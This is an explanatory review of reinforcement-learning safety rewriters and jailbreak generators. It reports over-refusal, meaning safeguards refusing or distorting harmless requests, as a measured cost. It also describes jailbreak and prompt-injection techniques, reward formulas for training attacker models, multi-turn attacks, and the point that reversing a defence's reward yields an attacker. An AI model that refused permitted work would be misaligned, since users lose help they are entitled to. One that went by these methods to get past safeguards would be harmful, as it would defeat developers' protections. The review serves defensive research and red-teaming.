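# Safety rewriters and jailbreak generators: how far one is the other with the reward reversed

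## What are safety rewriters and jailbreak generators?

A safety rewriter is a language model that rephrases what a user types before a second language model, the target model, reads it, so that the target model's answer is safe and still useful. A jailbreak generator is a language model that rephrases requests so that the target model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. Security teams use jailbreak generators to test their own systems, and other people can use them to get the forbidden help. Researchers often build the two tools in much the same way, by reinforcement learning. The rewriting model generates different wordings, a judge scores the target model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring wordings more common. The obvious difference is that the judge rewards safe, useful answers when training a safety rewriter and forbidden help when training a jailbreak generator.

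Both tools are useful mainly because a model's behaviour depends quite a lot on how people ask for something, as well as on what they ask for.

### Refusals and rewording

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. The traditional method trains a model to either comply or refuse, depending on whether the request looks harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle the result can be. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, the same technical question about pyrotechnics in two wordings. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full, with figures. The second sounded slightly more like someone with a plan, and o3 refused.

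o3 had therefore learned partly to distinguish between ways of talking, so anyone who can reword a request in the right way, without changing its content, can get it answered. Even a simple rewording can work. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and found that changing only the style of harmful requests sharply raised their success rate, to an average of 62% for versions written by hand.

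OpenAI's remedy, which it used for GPT-5, was to grade the answer instead of the decision to refuse. During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues report that this made models safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and more helpful overall.

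It did not end the problem. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that testers had eventually jailbroken every frontier system, although for some models the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. By July 2026 the cost of a jailbreak varied widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above roughly $14,000. Attackers can still use rewording, but it is no longer cheap against the best-defended models.

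### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaking as a procedure. An attacker takes a harmful request that the target model would normally refuse, transforms it, gives the result to the target and collects the answer. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge decides that the answer fulfils the original request.

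The judge compares the answer with the original request because the transformed version may look nothing like it. An attack fails if it gets an answer only to a different, harmless question.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task that no developer trains a model to refuse, but here the instruction came from the wrong person. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the indirect form, where the attack sits in outside material such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. They also count a direct form, in which the user types something meant to override the instructions of the company that runs the application.

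*SoK*, a survey of injection attacks by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), gives the clearest distinction between the terms. It defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that safety training was supposed to block, and an injection by its method, which is to override someone's legitimate instructions for any purpose. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is therefore only an injection, while tricking a model that has no instructions from anyone else into giving forbidden advice is only a jailbreak. An attack can also be both, since injected text may contain a jailbreak, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out.

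The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters because much of the 2026 work concerns injection. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, learned mainly to find prompt injections, in what OpenAI calls the largest documented safety training run. Its results may not carry over to jailbreaks. When a model reads an injected email, it helps that emails aren't supposed to give it instructions. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who is allowed to give instructions, so the model has to judge the request itself. The distinction also matters for rewriters, because one that sits only between the user and the target never processes the web page that the target fetches later.

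### The shared pipeline

Safety rewriters and jailbreak generators both work in a chain of three models. The first model rewrites an input, the target model answers the rewrite as it would any other prompt, and the judge scores the answer. The judge may be a small classifier or a full language model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe a defensive version in full. Their rewriting model stands between users and the target, and they score each answer for quality and safety, then take a weighted average. The quality score compares the answer with what the user first typed. The definition of a jailbreak includes the same comparison for the same purpose. Here, it penalizes a rewriter that gets perfectly safe answers by turning every message into a question about the weather. This requirement is intent preservation,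 meaning that a rewrite should still ask for what the original asked for.

Training usually begins with imitation. Wang and colleagues first show their model pairs of prompts, before and after improvement, until it can produce reasonable rewrites. (The defence in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) starts from different pairs, and learns to recover the plain harmful request from its disguised version.) Imitation alone tells the rewriting model nothing about how a particular target will react, and for that it needs reinforcement learning. One round goes like this:

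1. Take an input from the training set. For a safety rewriter it may be an ordinary question or a known jailbreak; for a jailbreak generator it is a request that the target refuses.
2. Sample several different rewrites of it from the rewriting model.
3. Pass each rewrite to the target and collect the answers.
4. Have the judge score every answer. The score is the reward.
5. Adjust the rewriting model so that rewrites with high-scoring answers become more likely and the others less likely.

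The process then repeats with new inputs, many thousands of times if needed. In the simplest arrangement, only the rewriting model changes, while the target and the judge stay fixed.

The rewriting model in this loop is called the policy. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Here the situation is the input and the action is a whole rewrite. When companies train a chatbot this way, the judge grades the chatbot's own words, but a rewriting model is graded on words that another model wrote and has to learn by trial which changes in its own output affect that grade.

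### How the scores change the model

Step 5 hides most of the machinery. The two algorithms that come up most often are PPO and GRPO.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much the policy gains from any single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the rule that once an update has made a sampled output more or less likely by a set proportion, the training objective offers no further gain for moving its probability in the same direction. This keeps one lucky score from damaging the model. PPO also needs an estimate of what score to expect, so that it can tell good luck from a good rewrite, and it normally trains a second network to predict that score.

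*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average score as the expectation. Suppose four rewrites of one message lead to answers scoring 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewrites about +1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. Training then makes the first rewrite more likely, leaves the second roughly alone and makes the other two less likely. Nobody has to specify what a good rewrite looks like. But if all four answers scored the same, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scores. This is a problem for anyone training an attacker against a target that refuses everything.

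Left to itself, a policy that chases a score will drift into strange places. Lambert lists the symptoms of pushing too hard on a reward, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and plain nonsense. Rewriting models are prone to this because the target may respond well to text that no person could read. Wang and colleagues point to RLPrompt, an earlier system for optimising prompts, whose output was often garbled. The usual guard is a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away from it. In Wang and colleagues' version the quantity to maximise is, on average over the training inputs,

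*R*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

where *x* is the user's input, *y* is the target's answer, *R* is the judge's score, *π* is the policy and *π*ref is the reference model. A large *β* keeps the rewrites close to what the starting model would have written, and a small one gives the policy more room to chase the score. The formula contains nothing that is peculiar to defence. All of that is inside *R*.

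The penalty does not correct the judge's errors. The policy can still learn to produce text that the judge wrongly scores as safe or harmful, and Lambert regards some of this as unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model.

### Access and measurement

The training loop only needs to send text to the target and read the text it returns. Xu and colleagues call this black-box access, and any paying customer of a commercial model has it. White-box access means having the model's internals: its parameters, its architecture, and the gradients that show how a small change in the input would change the output. With gradients, an attacker can optimise a prompt directly. The same distinction applies to defences, and Wang and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method works on closed models. GPT-Red's access was between the two. It could make only a limited number of queries to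 the model it was attacking, but it often received the probabilities behind that model's words as well as the words.

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, but papers compute it in different ways. Wang and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeed, while Wallace and colleagues report the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten, tried ten times independently on every case, has a success rate of 10% by the first method and about 65% by the second. Comparing rates across papers therefore means little without knowing how many tries the attacker had.

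### Rewriters among other defences

Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act. Some screen the input before it reaches the target, while others add safety instructions to the target's system prompt, retrain the target, intervene while it is writing, or check the finished answer. Retraining, which includes refusal training, is among the most common in the research they survey. A safety rewriter acts at the same point as an input filter, but it changes the message instead of blocking it. That is its main attraction, since filters sometimes refuse innocent users by mistake. Going by public accounts, rewriters are still mostly a research idea and not common in industry. FAR.AI's description of the safeguards around frontier models lists refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning, but does not mention rewriting.

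### The same tool?

People who build safety rewriters know that they resemble jailbreak generators. Wang and colleagues note early in their paper that rewriting can improve a model's answers and can also be used to attack it. The two also have nearly the same definition. Wang and colleagues want a rewrite that keeps the original's meaning and is safer for the target model to read. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) has a category of prompt-rewriting attacks, which change the form of a malicious request but keep its meaning to get it past the target's safeguards.

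A team that publishes a safety rewriter may also release its training code, its judge and a large collection of training jailbreaks. Someone who wanted a jailbreak generator could download all of it and would seemingly only have to reverse the reward. If the same pipeline can train both, does publishing the defence amount to publishing an attack?

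## How does a learned safety rewriter work, and how well?

Whether publishing a safety rewriter helps attackers depends partly on what it contains and how much protection it gives. Most rewriters trained since 2024 stop a large share of known jailbreaks. But few of the tests involve an attacker who can practise against the rewriter, and some rewriters make answers to harmless questions worse.

Rewriting can protect the target in two ways. Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters that an algorithm found by trial and error, and almost any rewording breaks them. Other jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a story or a programming task. Restating the request plainly lets the target recognise it and refuse, as it was trained to.

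### Rewarding the target's answer

Wang and colleagues built one of the first rewriters trained by reinforcement learning. They started from Gemma-2B, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. After the imitation stage, they trained it with PPO on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks, using this reward:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *λ* · *R*q(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *λ*) · *R*s(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is what the user typed and *y* is the target's answer. *R*q is a quality score from a reward model, *R*s is a safety score, and *λ*, which Wang and colleagues set to one half, balances the two. The safety score comes from LlamaGuard-2, a classifier that labels answers "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and colleagues use the probability it assigns to "safe" instead of the label, so a rewrite that raises this probability from 10% to 40% raises the safety score even though the label is still "unsafe".

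Adding the two scores is a weaker rule than multiplying them, which is what OpenAI did for GPT-5, because an unsafe answer still gets its quality score. The scales also differ: safety can't go above 1, while the average quality scores in Wang and colleagues' results run from about 1.5 to 5.6. With equal weights, one extra point of quality raises the total as much as turning a wholly unsafe answer into a wholly safe one. That may be part of why the training improved quality more reliably than safety.

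For the safety test, Wang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and disguised them with up to four attack methods. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The table gives average attack success rates and, in brackets, the share of answers to ordinary questions that beat those of a GPT-4 model.

| Target | No defence | Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 | Rewriter, imitation only | Rewriter, with reinforcement learning |
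|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.5% (4.9%) | 36.0% (1.6%) | 41.0% (4.6%) | 42.0% (4.6%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.0% (7.3%) | 9.0% (3.0%) | 18.5% (6.8%) | 10.5% (8.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.0% (11.6%) | 6.7% (9.8%) | 32.0% (13.3%) | 11.3% (16.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% (47.9%) | 2.7% (42.7%) | 5.3% (48.4%) | 3.3% (55.4%) |

The trained rewriter cut attack success on every target, but simply asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each prompt cut it further. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers on every target, by two thirds on Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot. The case for the trained rewriter is therefore that it gives up a little safety for much better answers. (It is also a far smaller model than GPT-3.5, so it had the harder job.)

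Most of the paraphraser's lead on Vicuna came from one attack, which hides requests inside other tasks such as completing code. That attack succeeded 6% of the time after paraphrasing and 52% of the time after the trained rewriter. Wang and colleagues found that the paraphraser dropped much of these prompts' content, which they consider unacceptable in many settings. They propose multiplying defence success by the similarity between the original prompt and the rewrite. Their rewriter averages 0.72 on this measure, against 0.69 for paraphrasing. But they calculate it on jailbreaks, and losing the meaning of a jailbreak doesn't harm honest users. The fall in the bracketed figures is better evidence of paraphrasing's drawbacks.

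Reinforcement learning made no clear difference to safety on Vicuna. The rewriter trained only by imitation did one percentage point better, a difference of two attempts out of 200. On Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the extra training helped, mostly against the attack that hides requests in other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tried training the target models directly with the same rewards, without a rewriter. Attack success on Vicuna barely changed, from 71.5% to 69.0%, and on Llama 2 it rose from 24.0% to 30.0%. Putting the rewriter in front of the retrained models lowered the rates to 36.5% and 18%, respectively. At least for these small models, the rewriter provided protection that direct training with the same rewards did not.

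### Learning during an attack

Wang and colleagues prepared every jailbreak against the undefended target and then sent it through the rewriter. Real attackers can do better by revising their prompt after each refusal and trying again, learning a little more each time. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, by Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, describes a rewriter that keeps training during such an attack.

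The rewriter first learns, through supervised training, to recover plain requests from jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning comes next because, as Kaneko and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which wording best balances safety and usefulness, so nobody can write it as a training example.

This second stage uses separate rewards for harmless and harmful inputs. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the similarity of two texts, from 0 to 1. For a harmless input with target answer *y*, good reference answer *g* and standard refusal *d*, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

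*S*(*y*, *g*) − max( [*S*(*y*, *d*) − *S*(*g*, *d*)] / [1 − *S*(*g*, *d*)], 0 )

The rewriter's reward rises as the target's answer gets closer to the good answer. A penalty applies once the target's answer is more similar to a refusal than the good answer is. If the good answer has a similarity of 0.2 to a refusal and the target's answer has 0.6, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. For harmful inputs, the refusal becomes the answer to match and an answer that gives the harmful help becomes the one to avoid, so the reward is highest when the target refuses.

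The online updates start once the system is in use. The system detects refusals using a list of 208 typical phrases. Whenever the target refuses an input, the system treats the input as harmful and trains the rewriter to make the refusal firmer, so that small variations on the same prompt also fail. It makes these updates after every five inputs. A penalty keeps the rewriter's parameters close to their pre-deployment values, and the system mixes in old training examples, harmful and harmless, so that the rewriter can still handle both kinds.

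An attacker who sends hundreds of near-identical prompts creates a further problem, because all of the resulting updates push the rewriter the same way. It could end up very good at blocking one prompt and bad at everything else. Kaneko and colleagues' solution is to keep a running average of past gradients, the directions in which earlier updates changed the model. They split each new gradient *g* into a part that lies along this average and a part at right angles to it, and shrink only the first:

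*g*′ = 0.01 · *g*∥ + *g*⊥

The online method damps the part of each update that repeats what the rewriter has already learned from the attack and keeps the part that is new. For example, if past updates pointed east and the new one points three units east and one unit north, the rewriter moves 0.03 units east and one unit north. This damping mattered more than any other part of the method that Kaneko and colleagues tested. Without it, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher.

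The results below are averages over four attack methods for GPT-4o mini and five for the other targets, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Target | No defence | Rewriter without online updates | Rewriter with online updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

This is a harder test than Wang and colleagues', since the attacks ran against the defended system and could react to it. Kaneko and colleagues also excluded the attack being tested from the rewriter's training data. About a third of attacks still got through, and they came from standard attack programs. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against this particular defence, could do better.

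The test also favored the online updates, because the rewriter kept learning throughout the evaluation and roughly a third of the tasks were harmful. A public chatbot would see far fewer attacks relative to ordinary messages, so the rewriter would have less to learn from.

Treating refused inputs as harmful could also cause errors, because targets sometimes refuse innocent questions and the online updates would then reinforce those mistakes in the rewriter. Kaneko and colleagues don't report how often the system refuses harmless requests. They measure perplexity, which is lower when the target assigns the correct answer a higher probability. On GPT-4o mini, perplexity fell from 6.8 without a rewriter to 5.7 with one, then rose to 5.9 with online updates. So the rewriter seems to have helped with ordinary questions overall, though the online updates slightly reduced the improvement.

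Kaneko and colleagues expected some improvement of this kind. Jailbreaks tend to be long, vague and complicated, while good prompts are short and clear. A rewriter that makes every prompt clearer could therefore both expose harmful requests and improve ordinary ones.

### Deciding what to rewrite

Most messages are harmless and need no safety rewrite, and some are so plainly harmful that there is nothing in them to save. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, trained a model that decides which kind of message it has before doing anything to it. The model first writes a short analysis of what the user might want, good and bad, and then picks one of four labels:

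- Completely unharmful and borderline unharmful queries go to the target, with a rewrite for clarity if the operator wants one.
- Borderline harmful queries go to the target after a rewrite that tries to remove the harmful part and keep the rest.
- Completely harmful queries get a refusal.

The training data came from six public safety datasets and one set of ordinary instructions, about 163,000 queries in total. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, wrote an analysis, label and rewrite for each query, and Shen and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate them. They then trained the models with GRPO on 24,000 harder examples. About 10,000 of these were queries on which the model had produced an unsafe rewrite or missed a plainly harmful request. The rest were harmless queries for which a rewrite improved the answer on some attempts but not all. When they included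 queries that were too hard to improve, the model learned to copy the query unchanged, which still earned the reward.

The reward is the sum of five scores for correct format, the right label, a safe rewrite, a useful answer and moderate length. Shen and colleagues rescale the usefulness score to between 0 and 1, which avoids the mismatch of scales in the 2024 rewriter. They leave out the KL penalty so that the model can explore more freely. The length score partly substitutes for that penalty. Without the length score, the model's outputs grew to more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), about twice as long as with it.

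For borderline harmful queries, half of the usefulness score compares the target's answer with the user's original query, and the other half compares it with the rewritten query. This deliberately relaxes intent preservation, because the rewriter is supposed to remove part of what the user asked for, and an answer that matched the original query perfectly would be a failure.

The 7-billion-parameter version of IntentionReasoner cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 74.4% to 0.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 40% to 0.8% on GPT-4o. Some of that reduction comes from refusing prompts rather than rewriting them. The attacks also weren't very demanding. Shen and colleagues generated three of the five against an unguarded model and used ready-made prompts for the other two. WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, already stopped all three of the generated attacks. We therefore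 can't infer much from the near-zero rates about how well IntentionReasoner would resist an attacker who can test prompts on it.

Imitation training alone had already brought average attack success for the largest version down to 0.4%, and reinforcement learning left it at 0.5%. For the two smaller versions, reinforcement learning raised it slightly. The extra training did improve the treatment of harmless and borderline queries. The share of harmless queries that the largest version refused fell from 4.1% to 0.0%, and GPT-4o's rating of the quality of its rewrites rose from 8.0 to 8.5 out of 10. Wang and colleagues' results on Vicuna fit the same pattern, but their results on Llama 2 don't.

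### Rewriting by imitation alone

If imitation can supply most of the safety, a developer might skip reinforcement learning. *VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that read images as well as text. These models have an extra weakness, because a sentence and a picture that are each harmless can be dangerous together. In the paper's example, someone writes about embracing a new world and attaches a photo looking down from a rooftop. A rewriter that sees only the text would miss the suggestion of suicide.

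To build training examples, Chen and colleagues collect one safe and one unsafe answer for each pair of prompt and image. A large model compares the answers to find what went wrong, looks for the cause in the text, the image or their combination, and writes a better prompt. This produced about 10,000 examples, which they used to train a 7-billion-parameter rewriter by ordinary supervised learning. They argue that reinforcement learning adds unnecessary complexity when there are good rewrites to copy. Kaneko and colleagues disagree that good enough rewrites exist to copy. Both could be right, since Chen and colleagues want a rewriter that works with any target model, while reinforcement learning fits a rewriter to the responses of a particular one.

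On SIUO, a benchmark of text and images that are safe separately but not together, the rewriter raised safety scores for all five open models that Chen and colleagues tested, but its effect on helpfulness varied. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weakest model, went from 3.8 to 6.8 out of 10 on safety and from 45% to 58% on helpfulness. InternVL2.5-78B, the largest, went from 5.2 to 6.4 on safety, but its helpfulness fell from 63% to 51%. These tests used fixed benchmark prompts, with no attacker searching for a way past the rewriter.

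Chen and colleagues also measured how the training data affects the balance between safety and usefulness. When they trained the rewriter only on harmful examples, the share of harmless prompts that InternVL2.5-38B handled well fell from 93% to 73%, apparently because the rewriter learned to treat every prompt as a threat. Adding fewer than 1,000 harmless examples to nearly 9,000 harmful ones brought the share back to 94%, while safety on one set of harmful prompts fell only from 8.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

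Examples of disguised and plain requests can also train the target itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 such pairs to teach a model to refuse a disguised request just as it refuses the plain one, and then tests it on 100 new requests in the same format. This removes the need for a second model, but only someone who can retrain the target can do it. (The same pairs, read in the other direction, show how to disguise a request.)

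### What happens to harmless requests

A rewriter processes far more harmless messages than attacks, so small harms to ordinary use add up. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an image generator whose prompt rewriter also removes unsafe content, proposes the sensible minimum standard that a rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. Several safety rewriters don't meet this standard.

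A safety rewriter can fail by over-refusing, which means turning down harmless requests. IntentionReasoner's over-refusal rate is 0.0%, compared with 18% to 20% for the strongest rival classifiers, but the rates are counted differently. Those classifiers can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", so every harmless query they flag counts as an over-refusal. For IntentionReasoner, Shen and colleagues count a harmless query only if the model labels it "completely harmful" and refuses outright. If the model labels it "borderline harmful" and rewrites it, that counts as a success, whatever the rewrite looks like. The evaluation also uses WildGuard to judge the safety of rewrites, as training did.

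*SRD-GUARD* (2026) measures over-refusal in a more ordinary way. Its method rewords a query to test whether it then looks more dangerous, and treats a doubtful query more strictly only if it does. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 8% when protecting a version of Llama 3 without safety training and 12% when protecting DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An older method that analyses the user's intention refused 46% and 38%. That is a large improvement, though a 12% refusal rate would still annoy many users if their questions are like these.

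Rewriting can also change what a question means. One query in Shen and colleagues' paper asks where to find the tax records of Princess Mononoke, a character in an animated film. IntentionReasoner labelled it "borderline unharmful" and rewrote it as a question about legal ways to get the records and alternatives to unauthorised methods. The user was probably joking or testing the model. The target model received a question about privacy law that the user hadn't asked, yet this counts as a success in the over-refusal figures.

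The improvements in ordinary answers are also less certain than they seem, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Putting IntentionReasoner in front of Qwen2.5-7B raised its win rate on a standard benchmark from 36.1% to 41.3%, but the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 36.9% to 36.5%. For DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, the corrected rate fell from 66.3% to 62.5%, so Shen and colleagues recommend that operators of strong models rewrite only borderline queries. Length may also explain some of Wang and colleagues' gains, since their rewriter made Vicuna's answers 55% longer and GPT-4o's 28% longer.

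Longer answers also add delay. Wang and colleagues put the added delay at 6% to 7%, but they compare rewriting time with answering time, which leaves out the extra time a longer answer takes. IntentionReasoner's largest version writes an average of about 230 tokens of analysis, label and rewrite, and the target model can't start until the rewriter has finished. Limiting rewrites to borderline harmful queries reduces the average to 184 tokens. Kaneko and colleagues found that online learning added only a few milliseconds to the average response.

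### Other things to rewrite

Some newer defences also rewrite text, but differ in what they rewrite or how. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) alters individual characters in the prompt before the target sees it, following a tree of rules built by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. The changes are meant to break the surface patterns that many jailbreaks rely on while leaving ordinary questions readable. The evaluation is unusually broad, covering 33 open models and 22 types of attack, and it measures how well harmless questions survive. However, even a long list of attack types can't show how well a defence would work against someone who had studied its rules.

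*D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the target's answers instead of the user's prompts. Automated attackers often use a judge's score for each answer to decide what to try next. D-Judge learns to reword answers so they keep their meaning but mislead that judge, which spoils the feedback the attack depends on. Training starts with imitation, then uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

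To defend against prompt injection, a rewriter has to clean outside material instead of the user's messages. *CommandSans* (2025) trains a model to delete any instruction aimed at an AI system from what tools return. Preserving meaning should be easier here than with user requests, since the model can delete every such instruction without judging whether it is harmful. But the cleaning model also has to read the injection and might obey it, so *CommandSans* uses a small model that is just capable enough to recognise instructions.

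*SPILLWAY* (2026) avoids that danger by using fixed rules instead of a model. One rule looks for the exact template that its test benchmark uses to mark injections, so good results on that benchmark may not carry over to injections written differently.

Cleaning the text can also come too late. *CausalArmor* (2026) cleans outside text only when it seems to be driving an agent's next action. By then the agent may have already included the injected instruction in its reasoning, and it can repeat the bad action even after the original text is gone. CausalArmor therefore also hides that reasoning and makes the agent plan again from the user's request and the cleaned text.

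## How does a learned jailbreak generator work?

The first learned attackers had an easier task than today's jailbreak generators. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) rewarded one language model for writing questions that drew offensive replies from another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.) The questions could be about anything, and any offensive reply counted. Without training, 3.7% of the attacker's questions worked. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) gave OpenAI's attacker a specific goal for each attack and rewarded attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

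Training an attacker to succeed at something is fairly easy if the target is weak enough and doesn't change. It is harder to train one that achieves the goal its trainers set, in more than one way and without misleading the judge.

### What the reward measures

A modern reward can have up to four parts: success against the target, preservation of the original intent, readable form and diversity. ANCHOR, a system for testing AI agents that run commands on a computer, uses the first three. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, took descriptions of crimes from US court records and trained a model to rewrite them as tasks that an agent would accept. Each rewrite earns

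*R* = 0.1 · *F* + 0.4 · *C* + 0.5 · *E*

*F* is 1 if the output has the required structure, and *C* is 1 if the target doesn't refuse. *E* is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the rewrite keeps the intent of the original task. The model could copy the task if the reward left out *C*, or ask for something harmless if it left out *E*. *F* matters less, but the training program uses the required structure to find the rewrite in the model's output.

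The table shows what different rewrites would earn, assuming they all have the right structure. The last column shows the result of multiplying *C* and *E* instead.

| Rewrite | Target's response | ANCHOR's reward | *C* × *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of the intent | Answers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps half of the intent | Answers | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Keeps all of the intent | Refuses | 0.6 | 0 |
| Asks for something harmless | Answers | 0.5 | 0 |

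ANCHOR gives intent more weight than non-refusal, so a faithful rewrite that the target refuses gets a slightly higher reward than a harmless question that it answers. Adding the two scores also lets the model learn when the target refuses every attempt, because more faithful rewrites still get higher rewards. If the scores were multiplied, every refused rewrite would get zero. The disadvantage of adding is that a rewrite can drift far from the original intent and still get a high reward. Any rewrite that gets an answer and keeps more than a fifth of the intent scores higher than a perfectly faithful one that the target refuses. Song and Qi partly guarded against this when testing the version of the model trained only by imitation, by replacing rewrites that had drifted too far with the original task.

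Three large open models refused 55% to 72% of the tasks as first written, 23% to 44% after the imitation-trained model rewrote them, and 2% to 9% after the version trained by reinforcement learning rewrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, refused 100%, 96% and 81% in the same three conditions. But an agent built from the trained models, which could keep trying over many turns, eventually got all eight target models to comply on a smaller set of 30 tasks.

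However, *C* only measures whether the target refused, so a vague answer earns as much as a detailed one. Song and Qi separately scored the harm in the tasks that the targets didn't refuse. Average scores ranged from 48 to 68 out of 100 across models after imitation training, and from 44 to 64 after reinforcement learning. So the extra training got more answers, but not more harmful ones. (The comparison isn't exact, because the second average includes tasks that the targets had previously refused.)

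Other designs judge the answer more closely. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, train an attacker that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, and score the target's final answer as

½ · *a* · (*κ* + *δ*)

where *a* is how well the answer matches the original intent, *κ* is how far the target complied and *δ* is how detailed the answer is, all from 0 to 1. Since *a* multiplies everything else, a detailed answer to the wrong question earns nothing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies a similar test when measuring attacks. An attack counts only if the answer is at least as harmful as a baseline answer to the original, unrewritten request.

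Checking an attack's structure isn't enough to keep it readable. The KL penalty helps here too. Perez and colleagues also used it to stop their attacker from settling on a single question. Their attacker succeeded most often with the weakest penalty they tried, but it repeated itself. The strongest penalty produced questions about as varied, and as likely to draw offensive replies, as those written by paid human testers. Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length, because their attacker could make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text. An attack also has to be one that a real attacker could carry out. Wallace and colleagues call this validity, and give the example of an attacker who controls part of a web page but can't change how the target's search tool works.

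### Collapse onto one style

ANCHOR has no reward for diversity. That may be fine for finding out whether an agent can be talked into a crime at all, but developers who want to fix a model's weaknesses need to find as many of them as possible. If success is the only reward, a hundred versions of one attack earn as much as a hundred different attacks. Once one style starts working, training makes it more common, so the attacker tries other styles less often and has fewer chances to discover that they work too, a problem called mode collapse.

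Reinforcement learning can make a jailbreak generator's attacks more successful but less varied. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and scored diversity by how different the attacks' meanings were. An untrained attacker that saw one example succeeded 1% of the time, with a diversity of 0.24. Plain reinforcement learning raised success to 96% but cut diversity to 0.02. Their full method has the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewards each new attempt for differing from the previous ones. It reached 79% success and a diversity of 0.14.

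Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this narrowing over three training runs in which success was the only reward. By the end, attacks on the same request were 37% to 39% less spread out than before training, while the first-attempt success rate had risen from 0–4% of requests to 58–85%. The narrowing wasn't immediate, and in two of the runs the attacks became more varied at first. But one family of tactics grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

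Some of this loss comes from how Tava measured it, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length puts the loss at about 30%. Tava's attacker also trained alongside a defender that was still learning, so the experiment can't show how much narrowing a fixed defender would have caused.

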